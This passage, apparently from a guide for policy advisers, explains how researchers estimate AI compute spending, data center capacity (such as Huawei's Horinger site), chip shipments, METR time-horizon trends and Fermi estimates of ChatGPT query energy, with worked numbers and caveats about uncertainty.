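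Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The figure came out 16 days after Anthropic published its unaudited third-quarter accounts and uses the same expense category, so it very probably comes from those accounts and not from an estimate based on chips and prices. It fits the other numbers, since it leaves about $9 billion for the first half of the year and would be 57% of the $17.5 billion in quarterly operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

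The $10 billion covers running Claude for customers as well as training, and it's hard to convert into a number of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip, an estimator who applied the long-term price to the whole bill would overstate the number of chips by a third. Prices like these also cast doubt on the assumption that hardware loses 28% of its value every year, since an old chip may hold its value well during a shortage.

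Other numbers in the same accounts are easy to misuse. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, but over roughly two decades. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares, while its operating loss was $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, it made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. An adviser asked whether Anthropic can afford its computers should look at the operating figures and the schedule of commitments before the net loss.

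### From power to chips

Accounts cover a whole company, so researchers estimate the size of a single data center from physical evidence. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which operators often remove with cooling towers and fans that are visible from above. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit in satellite images, measure and count the units, and work out how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. In the United States, operators also often need air-quality permits for backup generators or gas turbines, and the applications list the number and size of these machines. Both kinds of evidence tend to give an upper limit, because operators install spare equipment and fill buildings gradually.

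Power and chips are related by a short formula:

site power = number of chips × power of one chip × server overhead × facility overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. That makes the server overhead about 1.82. Cooling and electrical losses add around 8% in an efficient building, so 100,000 H100s need:

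100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 138 megawatts (MW)

Researchers usually use the formula in reverse, to estimate the number of chips from power. Dividing 138 MW by 700 watts without accounting for overheads would give 197,000 chips, almost twice the true number. Researchers also need to know whether a published figure is site power or IT power, which excludes facility overhead and would be 127 MW here.

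The formula needs different inputs for every chip, so researchers often convert their results to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines these by a chip's on-paper speed with 8-bit numbers, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025. That would power about 1.4 million H100s. If some of OpenAI's chips were newer and did more computation per watt, the same power would support more H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a chip can run a finished model. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index that includes them, according to its *Our latest work*.

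### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity without help from the company. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, and so need more cooling. Four of the remaining buildings appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

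Epoch AI then had to work out which buildings were running, and its *Huawei Horinger* gives the evidence by date. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but there was no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch counted it as unfinished. By May, cars were parked outside and each fan appeared as several colored images. This meant the fans were spinning, because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments. Three buildings were running by August. Epoch expects the fourth to open in late December. It found a local government notice that Huawei had completed a construction filing around September 23, and allowed three months after that to install servers.

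Epoch estimates the power in use at 170 MW, rising to 216 MW with the fourth building. The 216 MW figure seems to be based on a report that data centers in the Horinger area fill about 76% of their racks on average, since 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. If Huawei's buildings are full, they hold almost a third more chips than Epoch estimates.

No image shows which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip starts work four months after its sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the 910Cs amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000. At 170 MW, that is about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 1,275 for an H100. Anyone who assumed the site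 used Nvidia chips would have overestimated its computing capacity by about 65%.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, which gives the headline figure of 7%. The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, even assuming no uncertainty about Colossus 2. Horinger is clearly far behind, but Cottier and Bye's claim that it has under a tenth of the capacity is less certain. As a check, they point out that Horinger would have used only about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March. This shows that their estimate doesn't require more chips than were sold, but it isn't independent evidence, because they used the same sales estimates to help decide which chips were there.

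The site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. Multiplying that rate by 170 MW gives almost exactly the Horinger figure, and the same calculation matches every other cost on the site's timeline, so Epoch seems to have calculated the cost from the power alone. Huawei makes its own chips and builds in China, so its actual cost could be quite different, and a minister shouldn't quote the $6.4 billion as what Huawei paid.

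Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. But researchers can't estimate a national total from one site. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count covers more than a thousand data centers of all kinds, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

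Some of the chips in those buildings may have arrived illegally. Stewart reports a figure of $3 billion in chips smuggled through Malaysia, which comes from comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. Over the fifteen months from April 2024, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The imports were priced like AI servers, at $80,000 to $150,000 each, so the missing $3.2 billion would buy 21,000 to 40,000 of them. The mismatch would give a customs agency good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

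### Counting chips from revenue

Researchers can estimate how many chips of a given type exist without having to find the data centers that house them. They divide the seller's revenue from that type of chip by its average price. For example, the American company Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies the finished chips, reports its AI revenue every quarter but doesn't publish a count of TPUs.

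In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that the total computing capacity of its shipments doubled to two million H100-equivalents. Average capacity per TPU rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5, so more than half of the increase came from shipping more chips and the rest from shipping more powerful ones.

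Broadcom's accounts provide a rough check. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). If all of that had come from 800,000 TPUs, they would have sold for about $21,000 each. The real average should be lower, because the revenue also includes networking chips and processors for other customers. How much lower depends on the TPU share of revenue, and an error in that share causes a proportional error in the estimated chip count. For example, if TPUs brought in 60% of the revenue and an estimator assumed 80%, the count would be a third too high.

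Mismatched reporting periods can also distort an estimate. Broadcom's fiscal quarter ended on August 2 (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*), so it overlaps the July to September calendar quarter by only about a month. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following fiscal quarter. Weighting the revenue of the two fiscal quarters by the days each shares with the calendar quarter gives about $20 billion, which raises the ceiling on the average price from $21,000 to $25,000.

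A chip that Broadcom has shipped may also sit in a warehouse for a while. Hock Tan, its chief executive, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips but wonders whether customers will install them on time. Revenue is a good guide to how many chips customers own, but an official who wants to know how much computing those customers can do today has to subtract the chips still waiting for a building or power.

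## Fitting trend lines and testing whether they will hold

An estimate of one model's training compute or one company's chips describes a single date, but advisers usually need projections, such as how many models a threshold will cover in three years. To make them, researchers plot many estimates against time, fit a line and extend it. Fitting the line is quick and needs little code, but choosing the data and deciding how far to trust the projection take much longer.

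### The line on a log scale

Quantities such as training compute tend to grow by a similar factor each year, so they make a steep curve on an ordinary chart. Their logarithms make a roughly straight line:

ln C = a + bt

The trend line is ln C = a + bt, where C is the quantity, t is the time in years, a sets the line's height and b is its slope. C grows by a factor of e^b each year and doubles every ln 2 / b years. Regression software finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

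On a log scale, an estimate that is twice too high counts the same whether the model is tiny or enormous. If researchers fitted the raw FLOP figures instead, the few largest models would almost entirely determine the line. Rough estimates can also be good enough, because if they are all too high by the same factor, the line on the log scale moves up but its slope stays the same.

Small differences in slope compound quickly. Growth of 4x a year means a doubling time of six months, and growth of 5x means 5.2 months. The two lines are hard to tell apart on a chart with scattered points, but after five years the first gives an increase of 1,024x and the second 3,125x.

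The same uncertainty matters much less for predicting a date. A thousandfold increase takes 5.0 years at 4x a year and 4.3 years at 5x, a difference of about eight months. An adviser who has only a rough slope can therefore predict more reliably when training runs will pass a given size than how big they will be in a given year.

### Choosing the points

Epoch AI compared Chinese language models with those developed elsewhere, using data up to January 2025, and documented its choices unusually well. It found that the training compute of the largest Chinese models had grown 2.9x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x for the others.

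Epoch narrowed 2,361 models to 109, 49 of them Chinese. It kept only models that ranked among the ten largest in their group when they came out. A line through every model would also reflect how many small models universities and startups released. A line through only the record-setters would follow the frontier more closely but rest on very few points.

Epoch also dropped two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as outliers. It applied the top-ten rule before narrowing the data to language models. This order mainly excluded language models from before 2020 that were still catching up with the frontier. Including them would probably have made growth look faster, because low points at the start of a trend line make it steeper.

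The next choice is whether one line is enough. Growth may have changed pace at some point, so Epoch also tried fits with two segments. It tested every month as a possible breakpoint, as long as each segment had at least ten models, and compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

RSS is the total of the squared distances from the line, n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. The last term penalizes complexity, because a line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as one that can't. With 60 points, each extra parameter adds 4.1 to the score. If a bend counts as two parameters, its date and a new slope, it has to reduce RSS by about 13% to be worth including.

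When two fits had nearly equal scores, Epoch chose the one that better predicted data left out of the fit, and if that was also close, the simpler one. This gave a breakpoint in October 2021 for the Chinese models and none for the others. Other reasonable rules give different slopes:

| Rule | Chinese models, growth per year | Other models, growth per year | Yearly widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
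| Ten largest, with Epoch's tie-breaks | 2.9x | 4.8x | 1.7x |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 1.4x |
| Ten largest, lowest BIC score always wins | 3.5x | 4.3x | 1.2x |

Even the minimum of ten models per segment, which Epoch calls somewhat arbitrary, affects the slope. Lowering it to five changes the slope for the non-Chinese models from 4.8x to 4.4x.

The last column matters most to an official who wants to know whether China is falling behind, and it is less certain than either slope. The gap widens under all three rules, but over three years it would grow by a factor of 4.5 under the first and 1.9 under the last. It is fairly safe to tell a minister that the gap is widening, at least for the years the data cover, but not to say how fast.

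Epoch calculated its uncertainty by resampling the data 1,000 times and repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for a breakpoint. Researchers who search for a breakpoint and then treat its date as known will report uncertainty ranges that are too narrow.

### METR's time horizon

Unlike training compute, capability has no natural unit, and benchmark scores stop being informative once models approach 100%. To address this, Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The usual version is the 50% horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time.

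METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. It can be written as:

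p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. The sixfold difference implies a β of about 0.77. With that β, the curve predicts a 41% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of under a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

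The choice of success rate can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, nearly twice the 6.4 hours of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80%, Gemini leads with 90 minutes to Claude's 70, though the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. An official deciding what work to give a model without close checking should care more about the 80% comparison.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

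To get a trend, METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's horizon and fits a line through the release dates. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update released that January with more tasks, shows how much depends on where the line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
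| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest update to METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

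### Objections to the time horizon

The tasks behind METR's chart can't support the claim that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. People often share the chart to suggest this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic grading.

METR largely agrees. It compares the measured human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and says agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update also tested judgment directly. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful,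 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside the two companies. Naam converted scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR horizons at 80% success. The results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times longer than Google's. For the most capable models in September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

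A 33-fold gap is within the range METR expects between types of work, and part of it may come from the conversion. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, it is a more serious problem than the gap, because the trend on METR's tasks would not carry over to real work. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's latest rate, which is too short to establish a growth rate.

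Another weakness is that METR has few long tasks. Its January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is a factor of 11, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The longer tasks added in November should help, although many of their human times are also estimates.

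Changing the tasks can change the slope too. In the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This lowered the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214. Those two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them dropped from 188 days to 148 without either model changing. METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

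Errors in the human times seem less harmful to the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about those times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount only moves the line up or down. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, since its times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

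Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian replaced the assumed straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this flat range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models, which probably makes progress in those years look faster than it was. It also makes later growth more impressive, since each doubling has been harder to achieve.

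### Whether progress has accelerated

The shorter doubling times since 2024 raise the question of whether AI progress has sped up in general. Epoch AI first reported that its capabilities index had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more strictly. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, to each of four measures of capability. Epoch judged the curves by their predictions, because judging them by their fit to past data would have favored the more flexible ones. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. It also left out single points to see whether a different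 curve then predicted best.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's horizons and a set of math benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best overall, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

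A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have trained for lately. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

The acceleration in the index was still present in later data. Using data collected on September 1, 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. No model released between early June and mid-August set a record, but this was too little evidence to suggest a slowdown. The record of 162.5 was then two points below the trend line but still inside its 90% interval, and there had been two longer gaps between records since September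 2024.

The agreement between METR's horizons and Epoch's index is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both rely heavily on programming and math, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because software can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less, or not at all, in work that is harder to check.

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

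Epoch's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind the leading model and ended in first place, so about a fifth of its gain was catching up. The best score from any company rose about 18 points a year over roughly the same months. That is faster than the trend of 14, but it comes from only two endpoints, and researchers can nearly always find a steep stretch by choosing where to start and stop.

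A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' total revenue, which grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew 3x to 4x a year throughout and Anthropic's about 10x, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Similarly, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, the total grows 3.6x in the first year, 4.8x in the second and 6.7x in the third. A researcher should plot the parts separately before announcing an acceleration.

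### Reasons a line may bend

Researchers who extend a trend line assume that whatever caused the growth can continue. To test this, they split the trend into its causes and ask whether each one could plausibly continue until the forecast's end date.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this for the largest training runs. The compute used in these runs had been growing 4.6x a year. Spending on the hardware for such a run had been growing about 3x a year, so cheaper computation and longer runs accounted for the remaining 1.5x or so. If spending continues to triple each year, the largest cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch gives as a typical cost, that cluster would need about five gigawatts. The $1 trillion cluster in Epoch's aggressive scenario would need about 26 gigawatts.

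Epoch's first versions of these scenarios failed a test of this kind. When Epoch added up the power that all the projected training runs would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high in both the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch lowered its spending assumptions. In the final median scenario, growth in spending slows to 20% a year after 2030, as power and chip manufacturing become constraints. If the other factors continued as before, compute would then grow about 1.8x a year instead of 4.6x, doubling about every fourteen months instead of every five.

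Money is a separate limit. Epoch thought spending could keep tripling until 2030 because AI revenue was growing at a similar pace. An adviser can keep checking revenue growth without rerunning the model. If it falls well below 3x while spending continues to triple, companies will rely more and more on outside investors, and the trend will depend on whether those investors keep funding them.

A trend can also end without a shortage of chips or power, because companies find a better way to get the same result. Reinforcement learning gave OpenAI such a way, and GPT-5 broke the company's pattern of scaling up.

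The break was easy to miss in data on the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that the compute of those runs was growing 5x a year, or 56x over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best-performing models released in that time used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Researchers who assumed that the largest models were also the best would have badly overestimated the compute of the best models, even if their trend line fit the data well. A compute threshold meant to catch the most capable models has the same problem, since those models may not be the ones that used the most compute.

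Some growth rates can't last because the growing quantity is part of something larger. Compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months only while it was a small part of a training run. Once it makes up most of the run, it can't grow much faster than total training compute. Epoch expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year.

A trend line sometimes bends because the first years of a boom are unusual. For example, growth in the AI computing capacity sold each quarter fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Extending the sixfold rate for two and a half years would have given an 88-fold increase, compared with about tenfold at the slower rate. Because 2.5-fold growth is still very fast, a chart of the raw totals would have shown no sign of the slowdown. Researchers can see it by plotting the growth rate or by fitting the trend line in two segments.

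Many technologies eventually follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR doesn't fit one to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data can greatly change where the curve is predicted to level off. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but there may still be one, since the data so far are consistent with either an exponential or the first half of an S-curve.

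### How earlier extrapolations turned out

METR's original trend can now be checked against later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the best model would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. The reported figure is about a work week, roughly five times as long. METR has changed its tasks since it published the original trend, so the comparison is rough, but new tasks alone probably don't explain a gap that large.

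Extending the trend lines in the January 2026 update from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025 gives about 18 hours a year later with the trend from 2019, 34 with the trend from 2023 and 85 with the trend from 2024. A work week is closest to the 34-hour forecast. The longest record, from 2019, gave a forecast that was too slow, and the shortest, from 2024, gave one that was too fast.

People who adjusted the trend by judgment also made wrong forecasts, some too high and some too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, doubling about every 135 days, but reinforcement learning and larger training runs hadn't produced the big jump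 that seemed possible.

Five months later, Cotra made the opposite mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on January 14 for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. About three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at around 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. A work week by November is near the top of Cotra's range. Anson Ho's February forecast of about one working day was further off.

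These few forecasts of one measure don't show that forecasters are generally too cautious, but they suggest presenting the long-run and recent trends together, with a range wide enough to cover both. Cotra's range covered both and still contains the likely outcome, although its median was too low.

Epoch's projection of how many models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP is more directly relevant to regulation, and it will be much harder to score. In May 2025 the only such model in Epoch's data was Grok-3, which xAI had released that February. Epoch projected about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one.

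The counts depend on definitions that a law might not use. Epoch included only notable models, such as those that were highly cited or set a performance record. It also treated models built on the same original training run as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once, though a regulator might count them separately. The difference is largest for thresholds far below the frontier. At least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP when Epoch made its projection, but it considered only 156 of them notable.

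The 2027 projection's date is less than a month away, but outsiders have no reliable count to compare it with because so few leading models have a published or estimated figure. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold suggests that a count based on how capable models seem would be too high. Regulators who receive the companies' own figures could check the projection in an afternoon.

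## Fermi estimates and how their errors combine

Many questions that advisers get can't be answered from a company filing or a trend line, such as how much electricity a chatbot's answer uses or how many AI agents the world's chips could run. Researchers answer these with a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They split the unknown quantity into factors that they can guess separately, then multiply them. Working out how wrong the product might be takes more skill than the multiplication.

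### The procedure

1. Define the quantity precisely enough that a measurement could prove the estimate wrong. "Energy per query" needs a product, a date and a list of the machines that count.
2. Split it into factors for which some evidence exists.
3. Give each factor a low and a high value as well as a middle one. Most people make these ranges too narrow, though calibration training helps.
4. Multiply the middle values and combine the ranges.
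5. Estimate the same quantity by a second route that shares as few inputs as possible with the first.

For example, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments from the company's revenue and prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations through October 2025.

### Finding the middle of a wide range

Suppose a factor lies between 10 and 1,000. The ordinary average of the two ends is 505, which is about 50 times the low end but only about half the high end. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 100, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end, so it is the midpoint on a log scale. Epoch AI uses the geometric mean when a chip comes in versions with different memory speeds and nobody outside the company selling it knows which version sold best.

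The geometric mean gives a typical value, or median, but calculating a total requires the ordinary mean, which a few very large values can pull up. If a 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, and the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. An adviser who multiplies a typical query's energy by the number of queries will therefore underestimate total energy use.

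### Combining the errors

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add. If the 90% intervals of three factors extend k₁, k₂ and k₃ times above and below their middle values, the product's interval extends K times, where:

ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²]

If three factors are each uncertain by 3x, ln K is 1.10 × √3, or 1.90, so K is about 6.7. An error as large as 27x, the product of the three ranges, usually requires all three guesses to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, an error that large happens about once in 230 estimates.

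| Uncertainty of the three factors | How their errors are related | Uncertainty of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 3x, 3x, 3x | Independent | 6.7x |
| 3x, 3x, 3x | Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 15x |
| 3x, 3x, 3x | All wrong together | 27x |
| 10x, 2x, 2x | Independent | 12x |
| 3x, 2x, 2x | Independent | 4.4x |

The fourth and fifth rows show why researchers should work on the widest factor first. Eliminating the uncertainty in the two 2x factors in the fourth row would only reduce the product's uncertainty from 12x to 10x, while narrowing the 10x factor to 3x would reduce it to 4.4x.

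The second and third rows show the effect of a shared assumption. In Nesov's first compute estimate for Claude Opus, for example, any error in the parameter count entered the result twice. Errors can also offset each other. An estimator who sets a chip's utilization too low will overestimate how long it runs, but may also underestimate its power draw, because busier chips use more electricity. The formula doesn't show whether errors compound or offset each other, so the estimator has to consider what could make both factors in each pair wrong.

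### The energy of a ChatGPT query

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (February 2025) estimates the energy used by a typical text query to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time. It is a good test of Fermi estimation because two companies published their own figures a few months later.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per query | 500 | Deliberately high; the average in a large set of chatbot conversations was under 270 |
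| FLOP per token for each active parameter | 2 | One multiplication and one addition |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | A quarter of 400 billion, the top of Epoch's range for the model's total size |
| Peak speed of an H100 | 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Nvidia's datasheet, for 16-bit numbers |
| Utilization | 10% | Prices that companies charge to run open-weight models |
| Peak power per chip | 1,500 watts | Includes the rest of the server and the building |
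| Share of peak power used | 70% | Experiments by Microsoft researchers |

The first three factors give 10¹⁴ FLOP per query, which takes an H100 about one second at 10% utilization. At 1,050 watts, that uses 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh).

Utilization was hard to guess, so Epoch checked it against prices. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and at its peak 8-bit speed could generate a million Llama 3.1-405B tokens for about 22 cents. Hosting companies charged $3.50 on average, nearly 16 times as much. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of that peak, which Epoch rounded to 10%. But the energy estimate uses the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit one. At the same prices, utilization would be 13% of the 16-bit peak, which would lower the estimate to 0.23 Wh. Rounding up lowered the energy estimate and switching to the 16-bit peak raised it, so the two errors partly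 cancelled out.

Epoch also deliberately used high values to get the 0.3 Wh figure. With 50 billion active parameters and 265 output tokens, which are closer to its best guesses, the same calculation gives 0.08 Wh. Epoch wrote that other assumptions could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. Long inputs also raise it, to about 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens.

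The estimate replaced a widely quoted figure of 3 Wh, which the researcher Alex de Vries published in 2023. De Vries relied on a calculation by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that assumed 2,000 output tokens and a model with 175 billion parameters. Epoch's lower token count accounts for a factor of four in the tenfold gap between the estimates, and its smaller model accounts for a factor of 1.75, which multiply to seven. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from other differences, including a newer chip and a different assumption about power. Most of the gap therefore came from a guess about the length of ChatGPT's responses, which any user could have checked against their own chat history.

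Even a rough estimate like Epoch's can show that another estimate is much worse. hauntsaninja's *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* criticizes a Washington Post figure that works out at 140 Wh for a 100-word email. On Epoch's assumptions, that much energy would run an H100 for eight minutes, long enough to generate about 180,000 words.

### What the companies disclosed

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive published a number in passing. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, put "the average query" at about 0.34 Wh. Two months later, Google researchers gave a figure for its Gemini assistant along with a detailed method (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). Epoch published a newer number in a July 2026 guide (Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*). These figures look comparable but measure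 different things:

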